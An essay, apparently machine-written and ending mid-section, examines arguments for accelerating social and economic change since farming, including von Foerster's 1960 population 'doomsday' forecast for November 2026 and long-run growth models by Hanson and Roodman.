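# Accelerating Social Change Since the Agricultural Revolution, and the Claim That Technical Education Is Obsolete Before It Is Completed

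## The argument and the terms it depends on

Accelerating change is the idea that technology and the way people live have changed faster and faster over the course of history. Writers who hold this view usually start with farming, which people in several parts of the world took up from about 10,000 BC. They treat industrialisation, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century, as the next major acceleration. The idea is older than the computer. An anthology from Penn State University Press opens its classical texts on the subject with "A Law of Acceleration" by the American historian Henry Adams, who died in 1918. Some writers also claim that technical courses are becoming obsolete before students can complete them, and conclude that a break in history lies ahead.

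Put together, these claims make an argument of five steps:

1. Social and technical change has sped up since people began to farm.
2. The speed-up continues.
3. Training therefore goes out of date sooner in each generation.
4. At some point training is out of date before the student finishes it.
5. A discontinuity follows, that is, a change in the growth rate or in the way society works that is abrupt compared with the period before it.

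Premise 1 is historical, and one can test it against population counts, estimates of output and the dates of inventions. Premise 2 is partly a report on the present and partly an extrapolation. Premises 3 and 4 are inferences about education. Premise 3 applies a trend in society at large to the classroom, and premise 4 projects that trend forward. Premise 5 is an inference from the first four.

None of the inferences is automatic. A quantity that has sped up for a long time may be on the early part of a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the logistic equation for knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts. Premise 4 also doesn't follow from premise 3 alone, because it requires the useful life of training to fall below the length of the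 course. Suppose that training stays useful for 40 years in one generation, 30 in the next, then 25, then 22.5, with each drop half the size of the last. It goes out of date sooner every time but always lasts at least 20 years, far longer than any degree takes. Even if its useful life did fall below the length of the course, schools could respond by shortening courses or leaving more training to employers, without any abrupt change.

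### Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann

Premises 1, 2 and 5 appear together in one sentence of an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped create game theory and the modern computer. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". The acceleration seemed to them to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know.

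This is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed, though later writers often quote it as his prophecy. Ulam did not date the conversation or say which of the two men made which remark, and he described only how things appeared. The sentence was already in the draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, which Ulam described as written in haste (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Ulam mentioned neither farming nor schools, so premises 3 and 4 come from elsewhere. He also recorded that von Neumann had thought another calamity extremely likely almost immediately after the Second World War, and had been wrong.

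Von Neumann's own published view was more concrete. His 1955 Fortune essay, *Can we survive technology*, describes an "accelerating industrial revolution" that had run since the mid-eighteenth century and had met an absolute limit in the first half of the twentieth. The limit was the size of the earth, not technical progress itself. Earlier technology had always had more territory to spread into, which worked as a safety factor, but by then no more was left. This is a version of premises 1 and 5 in which the break comes from acceleration on a planet of fixed size.

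The phrase "essential singularity" also has a technical meaning, which both men knew. In complex analysis, it is a point near which a function behaves wildly, coming arbitrarily close to every possible value. A function that just goes to infinity has a different kind of singularity, called a pole. Ulam did not explain whether he meant the term strictly. If he did, it fits a loss of predictability better than infinite growth, and much of the later argument over singularities depends on that difference.

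### Steady, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether change has sped up depends on what one means by speed. The most useful measure is doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its doubling time lengthens. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so the doubling time shrinks.

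Under each rule in the table, a quantity starts at 100 and grows by about 2% in the first year. The table shows how many years each successive doubling takes.

| Rule | 100 to 200 | 200 to 400 | 400 to 800 | 800 to 1,600 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 2 units a year | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 750 |
| Exponential: 2% a year | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 140 |
| Hyperbolic: 2% a year at 100, 4% at 200, 8% at 400 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 47 |

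In the hyperbolic row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds 50 years, however many doublings one adds. The row follows the formula 5,000 / (50 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years since the start. The finite-time singularity is year 50, when the denominator becomes zero.

In all three rules, the yearly increase equals a constant times the quantity raised to some power *p*. Growth is steady when *p* = 0, exponential when *p* = 1, and hyperbolic, as in the table, when *p* = 2. According to Sandberg, if *p* is below 1, the quantity must have started from zero at some finite date in the past, and if *p* is above 1, it reaches infinity at some finite date in the future. At exactly 1 it does neither. The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) stress in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that the quantity reaches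 infinity at a finite date if its growth rate rises with any positive power of the quantity, however small.

The infinity may still be far off. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, works through the standard solution, which puts it 1/(*kr*) years ahead, where *r* is the present growth rate and *k* is the power with which that rate rises. In the table, *k* is 1 and *r* is 2%, which gives 50 years. If *k* were 0.1, it would be 500 years. A small uncertainty about the strength of the acceleration therefore makes the date when the formula breaks down very uncertain.

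A rising growth rate also doesn't have to produce an infinity. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates climb without bound but output stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. A growth rate that itself grows exponentially, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil claims for technology, belongs to Type I. Someone could therefore accept premises 1 and 2 in full without having to predict a singularity on any particular date.

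Many versions of the argument rest on a more common and more damaging mistake, which is to treat steady exponential growth as acceleration. At a constant 2% a year, a quantity of 100 gains 2 in the first year. After a century it is about 724 and gains 14 a year; after two centuries it is about 5,250 and gains 105. Because the yearly additions keep growing, the curve on an ordinary graph seems to bend sharply upwards just before the present, whatever the present date is. But the percentage rate is constant, so nothing has accelerated in the sense that premise 1 requires. Plotting the logarithm of the quantity avoids the mistake, because growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line and only a rising growth rate curves upwards.

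World population shows how easily growth at a constant rate can be mistaken for acceleration. Johansen and Sornette list the years in which it passed each billion as 1804, 1927, 1960, 1974, 1987 and 1999. The gaps shrink from 123 years to 33, 14, 13 and 12, but that alone doesn't prove acceleration. A population growing at a constant 2% would also pass its billions at shrinking intervals, of about 35, 20, 15, 11 and 9 years, because each new billion is a smaller share of the total. A better test is whether the doubling time shrinks. World population took more than 1,600 years to grow from 300 million to 600 million, 123 years to grow from one billion to two, and 47 to grow from two billion to four, so its growth did accelerate, at least up to 1974.

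Whether premise 3 follows from premise 1 depends on the same distinction. As a crude rule, assume that training is out of date once the knowledge in its field has doubled. Under exponential growth at 2% a year, that takes 35 years for both the grandmother and the granddaughter, so no generation is worse off. Training goes out of date sooner for each generation only if the growth rate rises. In the table's hyperbolic case, the doubling time drops to four years, the length of many degrees, at year 42, eight years before the formula becomes infinite. The events described in premises 4 and 5 then happen almost together, but only because both follow from the same curve, not because outdated degrees cause the break.

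The crude rule is itself open to doubt. Doubling the size of a field does not make the older half false, so a graduate who learned that half lacks the new material but has lost nothing. How far growth in knowledge destroys the value of earlier training has to be determined from evidence and cannot be calculated from a growth formula.

### Three senses of discontinuity

Premise 5 is the vaguest of the five because "discontinuity" can mean several things. Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and complained that writers often conflate them. Three senses matter for this argument.

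In one sense, a singularity is a point at which a formula gives an infinite value. The best-known case is a 1960 forecast that dated such a point to 2026. Everybody in this debate seems to agree that no real quantity can be infinite. Some economists conclude that a formula with this property must be wrong, and choose equations that exclude it. Sandberg thinks that is too strict, because a formula can fit the past and the near future well and fail only as the date approaches, when things it left out begin to matter. Johansen and Sornette likewise call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime. That seems a fair reading, but it makes the date much less dramatic. If growth has followed a hyperbola, it must depart from it before the singularity. It may do so by slowing down, and the formula cannot be used to predict what comes next.

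Another sense is a jump to a faster growth rate. The economists Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish this from both kinds of explosion. Their example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to something over 2% a year. A quantity growing at 0.1% a year doubles in about 700 years, while one growing at 2% doubles in 35. This kind of discontinuity does not depend on premise 2, because the growth rate can be quite flat for centuries before the jump, with no speed-up to give warning, and flat again afterward.

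The last sense is a point past which prediction fails. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described "a point where our models must be discarded". He expected superhuman intelligence to cause it, and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking only of ordinary progress. Where such a horizon lies depends on the observer. Nobody in 1750 could have described the world of 1950, but the people in between never lived through a year when their understanding failed, because the horizon moved forward with them. To count as a discontinuity in history, the horizon would have to come so close that people could not plan even for the next few years.

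Premise 4 connects most naturally to this last sense. A curriculum is a forecast of what graduates will need, and if a course is outdated before its students finish, that forecast has failed within a few years. Such a failure in one trade would be little evidence about the growth rate of the world economy and no evidence about an infinite quantity, so a writer who draws conclusions about either from obsolete degrees needs a further argument.

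### Technical, economic and social change

The word "change" in premise 1 also needs defining. Technical change is change in the methods and tools that people have. Economic growth is a rise in the output of goods and services, in total or per person. Social change is change in how people live together, including their families, occupations, beliefs and laws. These influence one another but can happen at different speeds. In *Of Historical Note*, an excerpt from his Fortune essay, von Neumann (1955) held that even modest technological changes "profoundly transform political and social relationships".

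The economist Michael Kremer's model of the long past, which Sandberg sets out, is a clear case of measures of change diverging. The model holds income per person at subsistence level. A better plough or crop raises the harvest, the larger harvest feeds more people, and more people come up with more inventions. Technology, population and total output all grow at a rising percentage rate, but the average person gets no richer. A historian of such a world would correctly find strong acceleration in total output and none in the living standards of a peasant family.

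Social change is harder to measure. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *What is Social Acceleration*, distinguishes it from technical acceleration and from the pace of life, meaning how much people try to fit into a day. He finds it paradoxical that people run short of time despite owning so many time-saving devices. LSE's *Book review social acceleration a new theory of modernity* (2013) explains that, for Rosa, social change accelerates when the present "contracts", meaning that past experience remains a good guide to action for a shorter time. Premise 3 applies this idea to training, which is one kind of experience. It therefore needs its own measurements of occupations, habits and skills, because a faster machine or a larger economy is at best indirect evidence for it.

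## World population since farming and the forecast for November 2026

The forecast of a singularity in 2026 was about world population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to population estimates for the previous two thousand years and found that it went to infinity in November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist from Vienna and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. All three men worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Their paper is a useful test of premises 1 and 2 because its equation for accelerating growth gave a specific date, which has now passed.

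### From coalitions to a hyperbola

The derivation begins with births and deaths. Let *N* be the number of people, *γ* the yearly births per person and *θ* the yearly deaths per person. Population then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *γN* − *θN* = *aN*

where *a* is growth per head. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential.

Biologists often assume that *a* falls as a population becomes more crowded. If it falls in a straight line, *N* follows a logistic curve and levels off, as fruit flies do in milk bottles and bacteria do in petri dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that communicate poorly and so have to compete with one another. People, they argued, are different, because they can talk and form coalitions. In the limit, the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may also be a more effective one, in which case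 *a* rises with *N*. The authors tried a simple rule of this kind:

*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*)

Putting this into the first equation gives

d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

To solve it, divide both sides by the power of *N* and integrate:

*N*^(−1/*k*) = (*a*₀/*k*)(*t*₀ − *t*)

The constant of integration appears here as a date, *t*₀. The left side shrinks as the population grows, and both sides reach zero at *t*₀. Solving for *N* gives

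*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*, with *K* = (*k*/*a*₀)^*k*

The authors named *t*₀, the date of the finite-time singularity, "doomsday". Growth per head works out as *k*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which means that it depends only on how much time is left. With *k* = 1, the curve has the same form as 5,000/(50 − *t*), the hyperbolic example given earlier. (The *k* in the earlier expression 1/(*kr*) is the inverse of this one.)

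Everything after the rule for *a* is algebra, so the argument depends on that rule. The coalition argument gives a reason for *a* to rise with *N*, but not for the rise to follow a power law, and it gives no value for *k*. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposes the rule tentatively, to be judged by how well it fits the data.

### How well the formula fitted

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit, which left out the year 1958 itself, gave these values:

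- *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- *K* = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- *k* = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root mean square deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%.

The exact day was partly a joke. The value 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032. Von Foerster picked a Friday the 13th within that range, according to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), and the day was also his 115th birthday. He did not expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published soon after the paper, presents the equation as an attention-getting illustration of where ever-faster growth leads. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". The evidence against the formula therefore comes from the population figures, since the passing of 13 November refutes very little.

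In the paper's general equation, the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/*k*)) times the time left. The coefficient is 0.503 with the paper's value of *k*, but the paper gives 0.445, which does not follow from the equation. With the corrected figure, the formula's population doubles each time about half of the remaining years pass. It is 2.8 billion at the start of 1960, when 66.87 years are left, 5.6 billion in 1993, 11 billion in 2010 and 22 billion in 2018.

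"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" supports its date by arguing that earlier rulers could have worked it out from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have been right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, a single formula described population growth fairly well for a long time. This doesn't show that the formula would hold for another 66 years, since each ruler would have been extrapolating through a period in which it happened to keep working.

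The fit is also less impressive for the distant past. The 24 estimates begin about ten thousand years after the first farming, so they cover only the last sixth of the period that premise 1 describes, and the early part of that sixth is doubtful. On the estimates quoted earlier, world population took more than 1,600 years to grow from 300 million to 600 million, but the formula gives about 320 years, from roughly 1390 to 1711. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, says in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that the model fits exceptionally well only from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. Those three and a half centuries of shrinking doubling times are still good evidence for acceleration in that period. Evidence for a single law running back to the first farmers would have to come from ancient population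 estimates, which are much less certain.

The paper also playfully extends its curve into the far past. The curve gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is imaginable, but it puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's estimate of when the universe began.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

Kremer's 1993 model replaces coalitions with inventions, which are more definite. In its simplest form, it needs two assumptions. The first is that each person has a small chance of having a useful idea, which everybody else can then copy. An idea that helps a million farmers can help two million without any further inventing, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. The second is the subsistence assumption described earlier, which makes population rise in step with technology.

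If technology grows at a rate proportional to *N*, and *N* keeps pace with technology, the growth rate of population is proportional to *N* as well:

d*N*/d*t* = *cN*²

This is the 1960 equation with *k* = 1. The fitted value, 0.990 ± 0.009, is about one margin of error below 1. The economic model therefore explains why *k* should be close to 1, which the coalition argument did not.

A good fit to world totals does not show that Kremer's mechanism produced the curve, because coalitions and inventions lead to the same equation. The fit also does not show whether technology drove population growth or the reverse. Von Foerster and colleagues did not insist on either direction. They thought people had always found the technology to feed themselves, or else had always produced enough people to master their technical tasks. Ediev suggests another version, in which larger populations produce more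 knowledge, which helps more people survive and so increases the population further. In this version, growth comes mainly from fewer deaths, especially among children.

The choice between these accounts matters because growth could slow at a different point under each. If growth comes from falling child mortality, it must slow once nearly all children survive, however many new ideas people have. In Kremer's account, growth continues as long as people use extra food to raise more children. A curve fitted to past population totals cannot show when either condition will end. Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, makes much the same criticism of the 1960 paper. He considers its mathematics sound but thinks it was a mistake to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law.

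### Ahead of schedule until about 1993

World population stayed ahead of the forecast for three decades. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the exchanges that followed in *Science*, which had published the forecast. Two batches of letters appeared in 1961, and the forecasters replied in 1962 with a piece on "projections" versus "forecasts". James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975, and Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987.

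A simple calculation supports Umpleby's title. The table compares the year in which the formula reaches each total, rounded to the nearest year, with the year in which the world's population reached it. The last date is when the UN announced the eight billionth person, as given in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*.

| World population | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1838 | 1804 |
| 2 billion | 1933 | 1927 |
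| 3 billion | 1965 | 1960 |
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 |
| 5 billion | 1990 | 1987 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 |
| 8 billion | 2004 | 2022 |

World population was six years ahead of the formula in 1974 and still three years ahead in 1987, and it did not fall behind until about 1993. The formula did better than many professional projections of the 1970s and 1980s, as IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts.

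Yet growth rates show that the process had changed well before then. Between 1960 and 1974 world population grew by about 2.1% a year, while the formula required a rate that rose from 1.5% to 1.9%. Between 1974 and 1987 actual growth slowed to about 1.7% a year, and the required rate climbed to 2.5%. Population was still ahead in 1987 only because of the lead it already had. Comparing growth rates instead of totals could have revealed the formula's failure ten years earlier. This is a general problem in testing premise 2, because a total includes all past growth and can stay close to an accelerating curve long after the acceleration has ended.

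Once the formula's figures exceeded the actual population, the gap widened quickly. The formula gives 6.9 billion for the start of 2000, when the actual population was a little over 6 billion. It gives 27 billion for the start of 2020, when the actual population was still below 8 billion.

### The demographic transition

The growth rate of world population peaked in the early 1960s, according to remarks by the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, so the acceleration ended within a few years of the paper that extrapolated it.

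Demographers objected that the doubling time could not shrink indefinitely, because a pregnancy takes about nine months. That is true, but the formula does not require a doubling in nine months until May 2025, so the objection rules out only the last year and a half of the forecast. Ediev's point about the biological limits of fertility applies much earlier. A population with 40 births a year for every thousand people, which is a high rate, could not grow faster than 4% a year even if nobody died. The formula requires faster growth than that from early 2002.

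The demographic transition, in which death rates and then birth rates fall as societies grow richer, slowed population growth long before it met any biological limit. A hypothetical country might start with 40 births and 38 deaths a year per thousand people, so it grows by 0.2% a year and takes about 350 years to double. Deaths then fall to 15 per thousand while births stay at 40, so growth jumps to 2.5% and the population doubles in 28 years. Some decades later births also fall to 15, and growth stops. The fast growth comes from the delay between the two falls, as the country passes from one nearly stationary state to another. A demographer who fitted a curve during that delay would find strong acceleration with no end in sight.

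The world as a whole went through a similar change, with countries starting at different times. Ediev attributes most of the strong growth of recent centuries to falling mortality, particularly among children. Once few children were dying, further declines in mortality could add little to growth. Meanwhile, people came to want fewer children, and almost everywhere they now say in surveys that they want about two. The average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

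This is very close to what von Foerster asked for. He called for a "peoplo-stat", a device that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to act on births, which meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level and the average family to just above two children. He expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and the suggestions he and his co-authors listed included heavy taxes on larger families. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Ediev comments that people had a built-in peoplo-stat all along and the model left it out.

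In Kremer's terms, the demographic transition broke the link between food and children. When a society with small families improves its harvests or factories, income per person rises instead of population. The link between people and ideas may well be intact. The world has nearly three times as many people as in 1960, so more people than ever could be inventing things. The end of accelerating population growth is therefore not enough to show that technical progress has stopped accelerating, but it does remove one source of acceleration. Once population peaks, inventive effort can keep growing only if a larger share of people take up research or something other than people, such as AI, does the inventing.

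### The day itself

An estimated 8.33 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. The UN projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) is 8,300,678,395 for 1 July 2026, with growth of 0.83% a year. Another four and a half months at that rate bring the total to 8.33 billion. For the same 1 July, the 1960 formula gives about 480 billion people, or roughly 9,000 per square mile of land, a density at which people already live in cities. The formula's total then rises to infinity by 13 November.

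At a growth rate of 0.83% a year, population takes about 84 years to double. The doubling from two billion to four billion, which ended in 1974, took 47 years. Premise 2 is therefore false for population, because the doubling time has been getting longer for about half a century.

Population is still growing because the large generations born when families were bigger are now having children. The UN (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. Its forecast for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one it made a decade earlier. According to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility has probably fallen below replacement level in 2026, and they expect population to peak much sooner, at about nine billion in 2056. The two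 forecasts differ on how far and how soon births will fall, but neither allows for a return to hyperbolic growth.

Demographers in dozens of countries are now more concerned about too few births than too many (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). Birchenall warns that people may be repeating von Foerster's mistake in reverse. He jokes that if Japan's current natural decrease of 0.77% a year were a universal law, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. A steady fall of 0.77% a year would leave about two million people by then, so the date must rest on some other rule. He extends the warning to forecasts about technology and AI, where today's rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

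The Complexity Science Hub, a research centre in Vienna, held a conference on 12 and 13 November. The programme in Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* ranged from the mathematics of singularities to doomsdays in religion and popular culture, and included "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". According to Life.ru's *В Вене собрались учёные обсуждать «несостоявшийся конец света»* (2026), Stefan Thurner, one of the organisers, described the 1960 paper's wording as a way to draw attention to a real problem. Other sessions dealt with ageing and its costs for pensions and health care.

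The participants do not seem to have issued a joint conclusion. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*, much of the discussion was about whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Speakers cited acid rain and the ozone layer as cases in which alarm, backed by evidence, led governments to act. The 1960 forecast is a poor example of this. Population growth began to slow within a few years of its publication, too soon for a paper in Science to have had much effect, and births later fell more because couples wanted two children than because people feared infinite population growth.

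## One accelerating curve or a few separate jumps

Since the demographic transition, population has been a poor guide to economic growth, so economists who study the very long run prefer gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimates it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. By these figures, it doubled about nine times before 1820 and between six and seven times after, on average once every 1,300 years and once every 30 years respectively.

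Everyone in this debate accepts that growth is far faster now than it was for most of history, but they disagree about how it got there. *A note on historical economic growth* sets out two possibilities, continuous acceleration and the emergence of a new growth mode. In the first, the growth rate has always risen with the size of the economy, and farming and industry are parts of a single curve. In the second, the growth rate stayed roughly constant for very long periods and jumped twice.

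The choice matters a great deal for premise 3. If there is one curve, each generation sees faster change than its parents did. If there were two jumps, economies grew as slowly in AD 1000 as in 3000 BC, and only the generations alive during a transition saw the pace change. In that case, the claim that training goes out of date sooner in every generation is false for nearly all of the last 10,000 years.

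### Hanson's growth modes

The main attempt to model the jumps is *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson. It takes the economic historian Brad De Long's history of world product and extends it back to two million BC. Hanson first described this history as a sum of exponential terms. Each term grows at its own constant rate from the beginning, but the faster ones start so small that they stay invisible until they overtake the slower ones. Taken literally, this means that the industrial economy was already growing among the first hunter-gatherers.

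A simple sum makes every transition fairly sharp, so he also tried combining an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch more sudden, and an *a* close to zero spreads it out. The best fit had *a* = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, activities that competed for the same land and labour. It had *a* = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which helped each other. The table gives the doubling times, with the rounder figures he used later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

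| Mode | Sum of exponentials | Flexible transitions | 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 900 years |
| Unnamed middle term | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |

Both versions fit closely, with an average error of less than 2%, against 10% for the best hyperbola. That comparison overstates their advantage, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. A test using only data up to 1900 is better evidence for them. The sum of exponentials implied that world product would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version with flexible transitions, which Hanson preferred, implied only a 22-fold increase.

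His forecast assumes that the next jump will resemble the previous ones. Farming cut the doubling time from 250,000 years to 900, a factor of about 280, and industry cut it from 900 to 15, a factor of 60. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 280 gives just under three weeks. The IEEE Spectrum article puts the next doubling time at "a week to a month", which is shorter than its own numbers imply. The 1998 paper gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks because it started from 6.3 years instead of 15.

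Two transitions are a very small sample. If the two factors are random draws from one bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, which is already a generous assumption, the standard formula gives a 50% chance that the next doubling time will be between 11 days and five months. The 95% range is so wide that it includes the economy slowing down. Both ranges also assume that there will be another jump, which two past jumps cannot establish.

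The choice of model matters just as much. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message posted that June, put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. The sum of exponentials, which fits the past almost as well as the version that gives two weeks, allows anything from 0.05 to four years. Dates for the jump vary even more, from 1963 to 2162 depending on what one assumes to repeat, and several have already passed. The abstract of Hanson (2000), a revision of the same paper, claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

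The hunting mode is the weakest part of the pattern. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. With so few points, he had to assume that growth between them was steady. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) examines both estimates. The first comes from genetic evidence and measures the breeding population, not everyone alive at the time. The second seems to contain an arithmetical error, since the area and density behind it multiply to 9.65 million people. That is more than the four million usually given for 10,000 BC, so the corrected figure would imply no growth over the intervening 740,000 years. The factor of 280 therefore deserves little confidence, which leaves one transition with reasonable data.

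### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the same kind of equation as the 1960 forecast, but for output and with chance added. In informal terms, his model is

growth rate = *sy*^*B* + *δ* + random shock

where *y* is output. The first term is the part of growth that depends on the size of the economy, and *δ* allows for steady decay, as tools wear out and people forget techniques. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If *B* is above zero, it is hyperbolic. Shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also lowers its later growth rate.

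The estimate of *B* from data covering 10,000 BC to 2019 is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the size-dependent part of growth by about 46%. Roodman ran the model many times from the same starting point to simulate alternative histories. Output goes to infinity by 3000 BC in one of them, and in others it still has not done so by AD 5000. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths.

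In simulations starting from output in 2019, half of the paths reach infinite output by 2047, give or take 16 years, and almost all do eventually. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* restates this result as a 50% chance that world growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2043. The 16-year margin does not account for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman, who did not expect infinite output, took the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might spike or collapse.

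There is also a theoretical argument for the curve. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, investment is four times as large, so each of the four rises from 2 to 6. Tripling them all multiplies output by 9, to 36. Growth speeds up because higher output allows more investment in all four, which raises output further. Standard models avoid this by having technology and labour grow at fixed rates that output cannot affect. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth only because economists assume it.

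This is a good argument that steady growth needs explaining, but it is not good evidence that growth has kept accelerating. Roodman's own tests count against a single smooth curve. When he fitted the model only to data before 1820, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when the fit included the earlier industrial growth, while the four values since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered at random instead of coming in runs.

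The model also does badly outside its chosen range. When extended back a million years, it gives humanity only about a 2% chance of ever taking off. When it is fitted to income per person, its median path reaches infinity by 6600 BC, because a smooth process can hardly produce a long flat stretch followed by a rise as sudden as that of the last few centuries.

### How far recent growth falls short

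Roodman draws a simple version of the curve, in which output goes to infinity in 2047. He gives two points that determine it, $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. On this curve, output is about $31 trillion in 2000, $42 trillion in 2007 and $79 trillion in 2019. Actual output was about $37 trillion, $50 trillion and $74 trillion, so the economy was still ahead of the curve in 2007 and only 7% behind it in 2019.

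The line fits growth rates less well, as it did for population. Output on the line grows by an average of 5.0% a year between 2000 and 2019, while actual output grew by 3.7%. By 2026 the line is at about $133 trillion and rising by 9% a year. If actual growth had continued at 3.7%, output would be about $95 trillion, more than a quarter below the line.

Even this comparison is too favorable to the curve, because the curve was fitted to data that already included the years up to 2019. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median projected date for the curve to reach infinity was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data made that date 16 years later, 2047. A May 2026 posting of the paper contains the June 2020 text, so it does not update the date.

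The next table compares the predictions of models fitted to data up to about 2000 with what happened afterwards. The model figures are approximate and follow from the published doubling times, transition dates and exponents.

| Model | World output in 2019 as a multiple of 2000 |
|---|---|
| Hanson, steady doubling every 15 years | 2.4 |
| Hanson, flexible transitions | 2.7 |
| Roodman, infinity in 2031 | 4.9 |
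| Actual output | 2.0 |

De Long's series, which Hanson used, includes an allowance for better and more varied goods. Adding the same allowance to actual output would raise the last figure to about 2.3, close to the steady 15-year doubling. The two models in which growth was still speeding up did worse, and Roodman's curve did worst by far. Two decades are too short to settle a question about ten thousand years, but they are the only decades whose data did not go into any of these models. The result is also consistent with the IEEE Spectrum article, where Hanson concedes that growth between 1950 and 2003 was relatively steady.

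The date for infinity was unstable in earlier periods as well. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* applied one hyperbolic model to different stretches of history. If growth had followed a single law, each stretch should have given roughly the same date. Growth between about AD 1 and 500 pointed to a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 to around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 to the late twentieth century.

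### Nielsen's case against any take-off

Ron Nielsen defends a much stricter version of the curve. In *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Absence of Takeoffs* (2016), he argues that world output shows no sudden take-off, whether around 1750 in the developed regions or around 1900 in the rest. He is arguing against the economist Oded Galor, in whose theory the world economy escapes from a long stagnation. Nielsen claims that Galor never properly analysed the figures he took from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

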